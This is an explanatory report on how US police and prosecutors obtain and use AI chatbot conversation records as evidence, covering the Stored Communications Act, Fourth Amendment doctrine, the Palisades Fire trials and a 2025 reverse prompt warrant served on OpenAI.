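# How police and prosecutors have used AI chatbot records, and whether providers should comply

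## How investigators obtain chatbot conversations, and what US law requires

The companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, usually keep users' conversations. US police and prosecutors have begun to use these chat records (the user's prompts, the chatbot's responses, and any uploaded or generated files) as evidence in criminal cases. They can get the records from the user's own phone or from the company, and the law treats those two sources very differently.

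A chatbot provider holds content data (the conversation itself) and non-content data, such as the user's name, email address, payment details and transaction history. Providers keep conversations so that users can return to them and engineers can improve the model (*From Prompt to Production*, Colorado Lawyer, 2026). Deleting a chat does not always erase it. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge handling copyright suits against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later scaled back the order, but litigants could still demand the logs OpenAI had already saved (Suarez and Mieczkowski, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026).

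Investigators want chat records because, like the search histories they have long sought, they can show what someone was thinking. Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* gives two examples of search evidence from Massachusetts. A jury convicted Brian Walshe of murdering his wife after prosecutors showed it his Google searches, including "10 ways to dispose of a dead body." At the trials of Karen Read over the death of a Boston police officer, lawyers disputed what a witness had meant by searching "(how) long to die in cold." Jurors have to infer the motive behind a search of a few words, whereas chatbot users often write a paragraph explaining their situation. Michael Price, a defense lawyer who directs litigation at the Fourth Amendment Center, says in Waldvogel and De Vynck's Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT.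 Their secrets ended up in court* (2026) that with a whole exchange there is "no guessing at what your thought process is." That is probably too strong, because people also use chatbots to write fiction, to joke and to ask about things that frighten them, and a longer record gives a prosecutor more lines to quote out of context.

### Four routes to a chat record

Chat records reach the authorities in four ways: police search a phone or computer, they serve legal process on the provider, they ask the provider for data in an emergency, or the provider reports a user on its own initiative.

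The Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search a phone. They do not need one if the person consents, and Price says that most people do. In September 2025, police in Springfield, Missouri, woke Ryan Schaefer, a university student they suspected of damaging 17 cars in a campus parking lot, and he agreed to let them look through his phone. They found that at about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT how much trouble he was in. He later added, "Is there any way they could know it was me." Schaefer pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years of probation.

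OpenAI had no decision to make in that case, because police had the phone and its owner's permission. Federal investigators also took financial executive Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude from his devices, under a broader search warrant. How AI companies should respond to government requests for data has no bearing on cases like these. Heppner argued that attorney-client privilege covered the conversations, but a judge disagreed in February 2026, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to consult it.

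Investigators seek conversations from a provider by serving legal process, a binding demand such as a subpoena, a court order or a search warrant. A search warrant has the strictest requirements, because a judge must find probable cause and the warrant must specify what officers may search or seize. Because a securities-fraud defendant named Kim knew about a warrant to OpenAI for his ChatGPT records, his lawyers were able to ask a Manhattan federal court to quash it in June 2026. They argued that it was too broad and would expose privileged work. Inner City Press (2026) reported that the judge told OpenAI not to respond until the court had ruled. The judge then let the warrant stand but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later.

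Searching a device can also lead investigators to demand records from the chatbot provider. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*, describes a stalking investigation in which agents seized a suspect's Chromebook, found visits to Grok in the browser history, and served xAI with a warrant. The records xAI turned over included the suspect's prompts.

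In an emergency request, police tell the provider that someone faces death or serious injury and ask for data without a court order or other legal process. The provider then has to decide whether to hand it over, usually quickly and on the officer's word.

Companies sometimes report users to law enforcement without being asked. From March 2026, a ChatGPT user in Florida, whom court documents name as Darren Zhou, repeatedly told the chatbot that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI uses software to flag dangerous conversations to human reviewers, and it contacted the FBI before any officer had asked it for anything. The FBI alerted police in Palm Beach County in May. Officers identified the woman and learned that Zhou had been sending her anonymous texts since the breakup. They wrote that the chats made the threats more credible. Zhou pleaded guilty in August to charges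 of stalking and making electronic threats and received eight years of probation.

The best public count comes from the Washington Post, whose reporters went through public records and local news and in August 2026 reported 12 court cases over two years in which someone had cited chatbot conversations. According to Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, the transcripts in many of these cases came from searched devices, and in a handful of instances an AI company had reported a user. The cases cover offenses from vandalism to fraud, but the count mixes criminal cases with civil ones. It is a minimum and cannot give a rate, because police and litigants do not have to present in court everything they collect. The cases are also not a representative sample of how investigators obtain conversations. Warrants to providers often stay under seal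 (the one to xAI still was in April 2026), so the count probably understates how often investigators go to the company.

### What the Stored Communications Act requires

When investigators do go to the company, the main statute is the Stored Communications Act (SCA). Congress passed it in 1986, when lawmakers worried that data held by an outside computer operator might have no constitutional protection. The act forbids covered providers to disclose the content of users' communications unless an exception applies, and it sets out the legal process police and prosecutors need to compel disclosure.

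The legal process investigators need depends on the type of data. *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) describes three classes. Investigators can get basic subscriber information, which includes a user's name, address, means of payment, session times and IP addresses, with a subpoena, which prosecutors can usually issue without asking a judge. Other non-content records require a court order. A judge grants one if investigators offer specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation, which is a lower standard than probable cause. Content requires a search warrant.

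In practice, investigators need a warrant for content. But on some readings of the Stored Communications Act, they can use legal process short of a warrant for content that is more than 180 days old or that the user has already opened. These exceptions made some sense when people downloaded their email and left little on the server. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, want Congress to replace them with a single warrant rule. The exceptions would be especially damaging for chatbots. Users read each response within seconds of sending the prompt, so an exception for opened content would cover nearly their whole chat history.

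A user can delete a conversation before investigators obtain a warrant, so section 2703(f) of the act lets investigators require a provider to preserve for 90 days any records it already holds, and for another 90 if they renew the request. They do not need a judge's approval for this, but they still need legal process before they can read the preserved copy.

Under the emergency exception in section 2702, a provider may give the government content or non-content data if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Disclosure is optional, so a provider that turns down an emergency request breaks no law, and the police can still seek a warrant. The exception applies even if no one requested the data, which makes it the most likely legal basis for a report like the one about Zhou.

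The SCA does not keep evidence out of court when police obtain it in breach of the statute, as a panel of privacy lawyers noted in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*. A user may be able to sue a provider that discloses data unlawfully, but a defendant who wants the chats excluded from a criminal trial will generally need a constitutional argument.

### The Fourth Amendment and the third-party doctrine

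The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government. Police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, and a search ordinarily needs a warrant. The third-party doctrine limits this protection for data people store with a company. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records the bank kept, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which held the same about phone numbers a caller dialed. The Court reasoned that people who give information to a business take the risk that the business will pass it to the government, and taken literally, that reasoning would leave every chatbot prompt unprotected.

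Courts have limited the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a commercial provider, so the government needs a warrant to get them. The court also held that the Stored Communications Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it allows the government to get emails without one. *Warshak* binds federal courts in only four states, but technology companies across the country now routinely require a warrant for content. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. The Court reasoned that carrying a phone is practically unavoidable and that the records revealed too much about his life, but it described its holding as narrow.

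The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found that federal courts had apparently not decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, maintains that the Fourth Amendment already protects them. Case law does not yet establish this, but the argument from *Warshak* is a good one because a prompt, like an email, is something a person writes and entrusts to a company.

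The government's best reply is that an email provider carries a message to someone else, whereas a chatbot user is addressing the company's own product, much as a bank customer deals with the bank. One judge has already used language that would help this argument. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, according to the law firm Jones Walker, Judge Stein rejected the company's privacy objection to handing over chat logs partly because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to it. But that was a civil dispute between companies over evidence and involved no police search, so it does not decide the constitutional question. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on Google location data, *Chatrie v. United States*, makes the lack of a human recipient seem even less important, because the Court counted documents, photographs and calendars among the things users reasonably regard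 as their own.

### Does the statute cover a conversation with no second person?

The lack of a human correspondent is a bigger problem under the SCA, because the act protects data only when it is held by one of two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive electronic communications. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing. Congress had in mind email and businesses that rented time on someone else's computer. As of spring 2026, no reported decision had squarely settled whether the act covers a one-on-one conversation with a chatbot.

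Stephanie Pell, a former federal prosecutor, and Richard Salgado, who ran Google's responses to law enforcement for 13 years, think it does. They argue that Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly enough to cover information "even if there is no second party or communicant." In 1986, users were already sending data to outside computers just to have it stored or processed, and lawmakers knew this was part of the value of the new services. On this view, a prompt sent to an AI system for processing is the contents of an electronic communication.

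In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a surveillance-law scholar at Stanford, compares chatbot use to ordinary web browsing. When someone visits a website, there is also a computer at the other end, and she points out that courts have had no difficulty calling those transmissions electronic communications for over 20 years. Courts have argued more about what counts as content, but they have accepted search queries and information entered into web forms. Pfefferkorn would include the chatbot's responses too. She also notes that the federal agent who applied for a warrant to OpenAI in Maine in 2025 cited the SCA as the authority for it, though she concedes that he may simply have pasted in his usual template.

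The website cases only partly support her argument, because a transmission can be an electronic communication even if the company that receives it is not a covered provider. In 2005, a federal court in New York dismissed a Stored Communications Act (SCA) claim against JetBlue, whose passengers had given it their details online, because running a website did not make the airline a communication or computing service. Chatbot companies are easier to classify as covered providers because they sell computer processing.

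An argument from a social media case poses a greater threat to any protection the Stored Communications Act (SCA) gives chatbot conversations. Adrian Pina, charged in San Diego with murdering his brother, subpoenaed Snap and Meta for the brother's messages, and the companies answered that the SCA forbade them to comply. In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal ruled that it did not. The act protects content that a communication service holds in temporary storage or as a backup, and content that a computing service holds "solely" to provide storage or processing. Because Snap and Meta could also use their customers' messages for their own business purposes, the court held that the act did not cover them.

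The same reasoning would apply to any chatbot company that trains its models on users' chats, even though only one person is in the conversation. Pell and Salgado consider the ruling plainly wrong. They wrote that no other court had held anything like it, and that two federal appeals courts had treated messages kept for the user's later access as backups, which the act protects. They also argue that scanning content for malware, or using it to improve a product, is part of providing the service, and that almost everything a company does has a profit motive. They are surely right about malware. Training is a harder case, because a company that uses one customer's conversations to build a model for everyone else is doing something that customer did not need.

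The California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the decision, and the parties finished briefing in January 2025, according to the law firm GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court* page. If courts extended the theory to chatbots, the Fourth Amendment and state privacy laws would still limit what police could demand. But the SCA would no longer prohibit a provider from giving a user's conversations to the police or selling them.

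## ChatGPT records in the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion and the Palisades Fire trials

Two cases in which investigators used chat records began on the same day, January 1, 2025. In Las Vegas, a soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck and died inside it. Police described his chats at a press conference, but no court tested them because he was dead. In Los Angeles, a brush fire started that grew into the most destructive in the city's history. In June 2026, prosecutors showed a jury chats from the man accused of starting it, and ten of the twelve jurors voted to acquit him. A second jury convicted him in November.

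### The Cybertruck explosion

Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old Army Green Beret, shot himself outside the Trump International Hotel just before the Cybertruck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said at a January 7 briefing that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks, according to MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning*. *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion* (Atkinson, 2025) reported that Livelsberger asked the questions the day before he rented the truck in Denver.

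Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of generative AI a "game-changer" and said it was the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. Both statements could be true, since public information can still help someone build a bomb. But outsiders cannot check either one, because police released some of the prompts and, as the Australian magazine Information Age noted, none of the responses. The prompts show what Livelsberger wanted to know, but judging whether ChatGPT made the attack any easier would require reading its responses, which the public knows only through OpenAI's description.

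It is not public whether police got the conversations from Livelsberger's devices or from OpenAI. On January 7, police were still examining his laptop, phone and watch, and OpenAI said it was working with law enforcement. The company's description of ChatGPT's responses suggests that someone there had looked at the conversations, but OpenAI could have done that without giving police a copy.

These prompts are about as good as chat records get as evidence of planning, because Livelsberger asked about specific things shortly before he caused an explosion that involved them. But police hardly needed the chats, since he died at the scene and left notes giving his reasons.

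### Rinderknecht's chats, before and after the fire

The Palisades Fire broke out on January 7, 2025, killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of buildings. Federal investigators concluded that it was a continuation of the Lachman Fire, a small blaze that kept smoldering in underground roots after firefighters thought they had put it out on New Year's Day. In October 2025 agents arrested Jonathan Rinderknecht, a 29-year-old Uber driver who used to live nearby, and accused him of setting the Lachman Fire. An agent of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) laid out the evidence in an affidavit attached to the *Criminal Complaint* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California.

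The agent quoted only three ChatGPT prompts: one for a picture, one about burning a Bible and one about cigarettes. A grand jury then indicted Rinderknecht on three arson counts, and by the time of the trial prosecutors had a great deal more. The lead ATF investigator, Michael Montevidoni, had gone through more than 8,000 interactions with ChatGPT, which he said Rinderknecht used as a "diary," as Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind*, reported. These are the main items from the affidavit and the first trial:

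| Date | What Rinderknecht typed | Timing against the Lachman Fire |
|---|---|---|
| July 11, 2024 | A request for a painting of a burning forest, a fleeing crowd, and rich people laughing behind a wall | Almost six months before |
| 2024, exact date not public | "Why am I so angry all the time?" | Before |
| November 1, 2024 | That he had burned his Bible and felt liberated | Two months before |
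| Early hours of December 31, 2024 | Angry complaints, while he was also messaging a woman he had dated | Less than a day before |
| January 1, 2025, about 12:17 a.m. | Whether you are at fault for a fire that your cigarettes caused | About five minutes after a camera first recorded the fire |
| About the end of January 2025 | How to make sure he had deleted all media and messages from iCloud | About a month after |
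| Summer 2025 | A request for the address of DoorDash's chief executive, whom he said he was going to kill | About half a year after |

The affidavit gives a timeline for the night of the fire. A camera recorded the first sign of it at 12:12:01 a.m., and 30 seconds later Rinderknecht tried to call 911. Phone data put him in or near a hilltop clearing, 30 to 40 feet from where investigators think the fire started. That call and several more failed, probably because he had no signal. One connected at about 12:17, when he was almost at the bottom of the trail, and during it he typed the cigarette question. ChatGPT answered "Yes" and gave an explanation.

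Agents obtained more than 40 search warrants for Rinderknecht's home, car and digital records, and prosecutors introduced records from his phone and from OpenAI, according to Newsday (2026). OpenAI confirmed in Axios' *Palisades arson suspect allegedly used ChatGPT to create images of burning city* (2025) that it had "responded to standard law enforcement requests" about him. The source of most of the prompts is not public. The cigarette question was on his iPhone, in a three-minute screen recording he made as he walked down the hill. The iCloud question can't have been on the devices that agents seized in January, because he asked it about a week later. It may have come from OpenAI, or from another Apple device that he gave investigators in February while trying to negotiate with them.

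An affidavit also includes only some of the evidence. The ATF agent stated that his was meant only to show probable cause and left out much of what he knew. The same caution applies to the 2026 Florida case against Hisham Abugharbieh, in which investigators quoted chatbot prompts in an affidavit. The charges against him are allegations. Before drawing conclusions from the prompts, a reader would want to see the chatbot's responses and the rest of the conversation, and to know when each prompt was sent relative to the alleged crime and whether anyone else could have used the account.

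### The first jury

Prosecutors told jurors at the first trial that Rinderknecht had wanted revenge on society. With no eyewitness or confession, they relied on evidence of his movements and mood. Camera footage and phone data put him at the top of the hill. Investigators had found a lighter in his glove compartment, and he admitted taking one up the trail, though he said he couldn't remember what kind. Uber passengers described him ranting about politics and the state of humanity. A behavioral analyst, Kevin Kelm, testified that Rinderknecht's conduct matched that of someone seeking "societal revenge," according to Fox News' *Palisades Fire suspect allegedly driven by 'societal revenge'*.

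Much of the evidence of motive came from the chats. Montevidoni testified that Rinderknecht had complained to ChatGPT about climate change and about rich people enslaving society, and that these grievances had intensified during 2024. Jurors also heard that he had repeatedly asked for images of a city engulfed in flames and floods, and cursed at the chatbot when it replied that the scenes were too violent (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026)).

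Judge Anne Hwang instructed jurors that the ChatGPT records, internet searches and other media were not evidence that Rinderknecht had committed arson, and that they could consider them only in deciding his motive, state of mind or intent. Federal courts generally don't let prosecutors argue that a defendant has a bad character and therefore probably committed the crime, and thousands of private complaints to a chatbot could easily lead a jury to reason that way.

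Steve Haney, Rinderknecht's lawyer, mostly argued that the chats were irrelevant. He told jurors it didn't matter whether they approved of "the way Jonathan uses his computer." He took the same approach to his client's Google searches for Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in December 2024, asking Montevidoni whether googling Mangione makes someone an arsonist. "I don't see the connection," Montevidoni said.

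Haney offered fireworks as an alternative explanation for the fire. *The Palisades Fire arson trial ended in a jury deadlock and mistrial* (Hannah, Watt and Andone) describes the defense witnesses, who included residents who had heard explosions and seen flashes around midnight and a security guard who had seen teenage boys coming down from the trailhead. The prosecution answered that a panoramic video Rinderknecht took shortly before the fire showed no fireworks, and that he had told investigators he saw none. Haney also found that Verizon had deleted its phone data before the investigation began, so agents could not rule out that a Verizon customer was on the hill.

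The jury deadlocked in late June, with ten votes for acquittal and two for conviction. One of the ten said outside court that there was "just not enough proof." A juror also told CBS LA that the ChatGPT logs proved nothing to her, because she talked to the chatbot all the time, and that hearing the defendant's use of it treated as a character flaw made her angry (TechSpot (2026)). This is the only direct report of what a juror in either trial thought of the chats. One juror's view can't explain a 10 to 2 vote, but it suggests that prosecutors will have a problem as more jurors use chatbots to vent, because fewer will find it sinister that a defendant did the same.

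### The second jury

Prosecutors dropped the count of setting timber on fire and tried Rinderknecht again in November on the other two counts. In his opening, prosecutor Matt O'Brien conceded that nobody had seen Rinderknecht start the fire. He said witnesses, video, phone data and analysis of the fire would show that Rinderknecht set it on purpose and then lied about it in an eight-hour interview. MyNewsLA's *Prosecutors Make Strong Case Against Palisades Arsonist in Second Trial* (2026) does not include ChatGPT in its account of that list. Prosecutors still argued that his motive was anger and loneliness.

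Haney again pointed to fireworks. In its last week, the trial stopped briefly because of a dispute over one of his experts, Thomas Guzman, a former US Forest Service investigator who had testified at both trials. Prosecutors accused the defense of withholding Guzman's material and asked Hwang to strike his testimony. Hwang had sent a federal agent to Guzman's hotel room to copy what he had, according to *Jury starts deliberations in Palisades Fire case after trial temporarily halted* (Abel, 2026).

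Speaking to reporters in the week of the verdict, Haney said that prosecutors had now offered the theory that a cigarette started the fire. He called this "clearly inconsistent" with their earlier insistence on a lighter and a sign that they were unsure of the cause (Paoletto (2026), in *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*). This is a defense lawyer's account of his opponents' argument, and in Abel's report from the same week, prosecutors still say that Rinderknecht used a lighter. If Haney was right, the new theory conflicts with the original affidavit, in which the ATF agent ruled out smoking. It would also change the meaning of the ChatGPT question, which prosecutors had presented as a fake excuse. If a cigarette did start the fire, the question looks more like a worried man's description of what had just happened. Carelessly dropping a cigarette would also not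 normally be arson, because the charges require malice.

On November 20, the jury convicted Rinderknecht on both counts. He faces five to 40 years in prison, and IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026) gives March 17, 2027, as the sentencing date.

The most important difference between the trials may have been Rinderknecht's testimony. At the first, his lawyer said he was not expected to testify, according to KRDO. Eastman (2026) reported in *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* that, after the second, jurors cited his testimony as key evidence against him. This is a single report from a conservative legal blog, but it's plausible, since prosecutors were already arguing that he had lied about where he was. The charges, the jurors and some of the arguments had also changed, so the conviction is weak evidence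 of how persuasive the chats were.

### Did the chats show planning or motive?

Livelsberger's prompts concerned the kind of thing he went on to do, but none of the prompts that reporters described from Rinderknecht's more than 8,000 interactions concerns how to light a fire or the hillside where this one began. The closest is his July 2024 request for a picture that included a burning forest, which looks little like a plan. The forest is part of a scene about inequality, in which the poor crowd against a gate and the rich dance behind it. He often wrote to ChatGPT about climate change, which would explain the burning forest (and the floods in his other images) without any interest in arson.

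The size of the archive further weakens the picture as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that only one in a thousand of an innocent person's chats would look incriminating after a fire. Someone with 8,000 interactions would have about eight such chats, and an investigator who reads everything will find them. The same problem arises for any defendant who has used a chatbot as a diary. Jurors should want to know how many prompts agents read to find the ones shown at trial, and what the others were about.

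The angry messages are better evidence, but of something narrower. They show fairly convincingly that Rinderknecht was lonely and resentful in 2024, and that he was still angry less than a day before the fire. Two passengers he drove late on New Year's Eve also remembered him as agitated, which gave prosecutors some support from outside the chats. But many people in Los Angeles were lonely or angry about money that night and did not start a fire. Motive helps a jury decide whether a man set a fire deliberately once it has good reason to think he set it. The first jury's doubts seem to have been about whether Rinderknecht set the fire.

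The DoorDash prompts are the most alarming in the archive, and Montevidoni used them to argue that Rinderknecht embraced vigilantism against the rich. But they date from the summer of 2025, when he had known for months that federal agents suspected him of causing a catastrophic fire. They may be good evidence of his state of mind by then, but they are much weaker evidence of what he was thinking on New Year's Eve.

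### Did they show that he knew he was guilty?

The cigarette question is the most interesting item in the case because it came so close in time to the fire and both sides can explain it. The ATF agent thought Rinderknecht had just lit the fire with a lighter and was manufacturing evidence by recording his screen, so that he could later show himself calling for help and worrying about a cigarette.

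The innocent reading is that Rinderknecht had been smoking, saw flames nearby and was afraid he had caused them. The affidavit leaves room for this, since he told investigators that he sometimes smoked and gave conflicting answers about whether he had done so on the hill that night. The agent ruled out a cigarette as the cause because of the weather and because the fire grew too quickly, but Rinderknecht could still have sincerely believed that a cigarette might have started it. The question would also be an odd alibi, since he would be blaming himself for carelessness when he could have said nothing about a cause.

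The screen recording is harder to explain innocently, since few people record their phones while reporting a fire. But someone who feared being blamed for an accident, and whose calls kept failing, might well want proof that he had tried to get help. He later told investigators that he first saw the fire from well down the trail, but his phone data put him in the clearing, where he stayed for more than a minute as the fire grew. The discrepancy is damaging and makes the agent's theory more credible, though a man who thought his cigarette had started the fire would also have had a reason to lie. The recording and the false account show that he was worried about blame, but not whether he was worried about being blamed for an accident or a crime.

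Investigators had Rinderknecht's exact words, the time to within a minute or so and a recording of him typing them, but they still had to guess why he asked his question. Michael Price thought that having a whole exchange would spare investigators that guessing. An arsonist, a careless smoker or a nervous bystander who had been smoking nearby could each have asked what Rinderknecht did, whereas Ryan Schaefer's question in the Missouri vandalism case makes little sense unless he had done something.

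Investigators interviewed Rinderknecht on January 24, 2025, searched his car the same day and seized his devices. Montevidoni testified that about a week later, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT how to make sure that all media and messages were gone from an iCloud account. *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (Hayes, 2026) also reported that he asked shortly after agents served a search warrant. Montevidoni took the question as an attempt to destroy evidence, and investigators never recovered the full contents of the account.

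Trying to delete files after a search is a more familiar sign of guilt than asking about cigarettes, and jurors could reasonably hold it against him. But it does not make clear what he was hiding. By then he knew that federal agents were going through his private life, and his accounts might have held embarrassing or otherwise illegal material unrelated to the fire. His question about deleting files would have been far more incriminating if he had asked it on the morning of January 1, before anyone suspected him, or if he had asked how to delete the videos from the hill.

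## The 2025 federal warrant to OpenAI for a ChatGPT user's identity

In a child abuse investigation that became public in October 2025, investigators had parts of a suspect's ChatGPT conversations and wanted to identify him, whereas in the Cybertruck and Palisades cases they already knew whose chats they wanted. The suspect had pasted the excerpts into messages to an undercover agent, and the government got a search warrant requiring OpenAI to find the account they came from. Forbes broke the story in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025), which described the warrant as the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. Brewster had read the warrant after a federal court in Maine unsealed it.

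The warrant is the first known of its kind, but similar ones may still be under seal, as this one had been until recently, according to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. OpenAI had reported disclosing users' content to governments in 2024, which its policy allows only in response to a warrant or an equivalent. It also confirmed in 2025 that it had answered requests about Rinderknecht. The method was newer, since Brewster knew of no earlier public case in which the authorities had given an AI company a prompt and asked who typed it.

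### What agents asked for

According to heise's *Precedent*, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a unit of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, had been looking since 2019 for a person suspected of running or moderating at least 15 forums that carried child sexual abuse material. The forums had at least 300,000 users and ran on Tor, a network that hides the internet addresses investigators would normally trace.

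The suspect told the undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and gave examples. He had asked, "What would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek?" He also pasted part of a comic poem, in the style of Donald Trump, about Trump's love of the Village People song "Y.M.C.A." The examples had nothing to do with child abuse, and were useful to HSI only because OpenAI could look for an account that contained the same text.

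Agents used the warrant to seek the names and addresses associated with the matching account, any payment data, and details of the user's other ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI returned an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

### How agents identified the suspect

Reports differ on whether OpenAI's data identified the user. heise's headline credited ChatGPT data, but its article said the department had not needed the data. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reported that the department had not asked OpenAI for identifying information because it believed it already knew who he was. The department probably did believe this, but the claim that it had not asked for identifying information conflicts with Brewster's description of the warrant, which lists names and addresses.

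The criminal complaint suggests that agents identified the suspect through more ordinary detective work. He had told the undercover agent that he had lived in Germany for seven years, that his father had served in Afghanistan, and that he wanted to work for the military but was too overweight. Military recruiters told agents about a man who had first interviewed in about June or July 2025 and was over the weight limit for his height. The suspect later said he was making progress with his weight, and the recruiters confirmed that their applicant now met the guidelines. Agents concluded that he was a 36-year-old who had worked at Ramstein Air Base in Germany.

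OpenAI's data therefore probably supported an identification that agents had made by other means, if it helped at all. Red Hot Cyber's *What you write on ChatGPT is evidence* (2025) also found it unclear whether the data was useful. The spreadsheet may have led agents to the man before they gathered the other clues, but nothing reported from the complaint relies on the spreadsheet.

The case is *United States v. Hoehner*. Prosecutors charged the defendant with one count of conspiracy to advertise child sexual abuse material, and he had not entered a plea when the story was first reported, according to Cybersecurity News' *DHS Asks OpenAI To Share Information on ChatGPT Prompts Used By Users*. Press coverage seems to have stopped there, so it is unclear how the prosecution has proceeded or whether his lawyers have challenged the warrant.

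### Google's experience with reverse warrants

Investigators seeking an ordinary warrant already have a suspect. When the FBI served xAI with a warrant for Grok prompts in the stalking case described earlier, it knew who the suspect was and could specify the account, as Pfefferkorn notes. With a reverse warrant, investigators start from a place, a search term or some other clue, and the company has to work out which users match it. Pfefferkorn calls the version used in Maine a "reverse prompt warrant."

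Police developed the technique with Google, mostly through geofence warrants, which ask for every phone that was near a crime scene at the time of the crime. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) grew out of one of these. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage did not identify him, but he had seemed to be talking on a cell phone as he approached. Police got a warrant for Google's data on phones within 150 meters of the building, and carried it out in three steps:

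1. Google gave them location data, without names, for 19 users who had been in the area during the hour around the robbery.
2. Officers chose nine of the 19, and Google provided two hours of each one's movements, inside and outside the circle.
3. Officers chose three of the nine, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty.

The officers had first asked for the extra data and account details of all 19 users, and Justice Jackson wrote that they cut the list only because Google insisted. Even the shorter list exposed people with no known connection to the robbery. The records of three of the nine users showed trips to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

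Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. At their peak, geofence warrants made up over a quarter of all the US warrants it received. In 2023 the company announced that it would change how it stored location history. It finished moving the data to users' own devices in July 2025 and has been unable to answer geofence warrants since.

Police have also asked Google who searched for particular words. Google resists at least some of these keyword warrants. Colorado's highest court held in 2023 that police need a warrant for a reverse keyword search, but Pennsylvania's held in 2025 that they do not, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

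### A distinctive prompt and a common question

The number of innocent people a reverse prompt warrant exposes depends mostly on what police ask the company to match. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a Google search for a street address where someone later sets a fire. The arsonist may have looked up the address, but so may party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier.

Because ChatGPT has so many users, a search for everyone who asked about a topic can identify many innocent people. Suppose someone in a city with a million ChatGPT users is poisoned with antifreeze, and police ask OpenAI for every local account that asked about antifreeze poisoning in the previous month. If one user in 10,000 asks about this in a typical month, because they have a dog or a toddler or are writing a murder mystery, OpenAI would find about 100 innocent accounts. If police asked for a full year, the total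 could reach 1,200. If they asked for one month across a country with 100 million users, it would be about 10,000, though neither wider search would make it more likely that the poisoner had used ChatGPT.

People also phrase the same question to a chatbot in many ways, so a search for exact words would miss most of them. Police would have to ask for everyone who raised a subject, and the company's staff or software would then have to decide which conversations counted.

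The Maine warrant, by contrast, was extremely narrow. Agents asked for the account that had entered one particular prompt and received two particular long responses. Several Star Trek fans might have asked the same Sherlock Holmes question, but ChatGPT usually words its response differently each time, so two accounts are very unlikely to contain the same long passages. The main risk of a false match was that the suspect had copied the text from someone else, and requiring both responses to come from one account reduced that risk.

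Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at EFF, told Forbes that the warrant appeared limited because it focused on two prompts from one user. Pfefferkorn agrees, and thinks the affidavit gave ample grounds for linking that user to the abuse sites. The warrant did affect only one person, but it was much broader than the two prompts. Agents also asked about his other conversations, even though a name and payment details would have been enough to identify him.

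Lynch and Pfefferkorn both worry about future warrants. Lynch wants AI companies to limit the data they collect. Pfefferkorn asks whether judges will approve reverse prompt warrants as readily as many approved keyword and location warrants, and whether prosecutors will look for a judge who will sign a broad one. She also asks what OpenAI would do about a warrant for everyone who had typed prompts about a protest, an abortion or their immigration status. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, and a prompt shared by thousands of users could not do that, but the company can change its policy. Damien Diggs, a former US Attorney in Texas, expects "a lot more warrants" like the one in Hoehner, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025).

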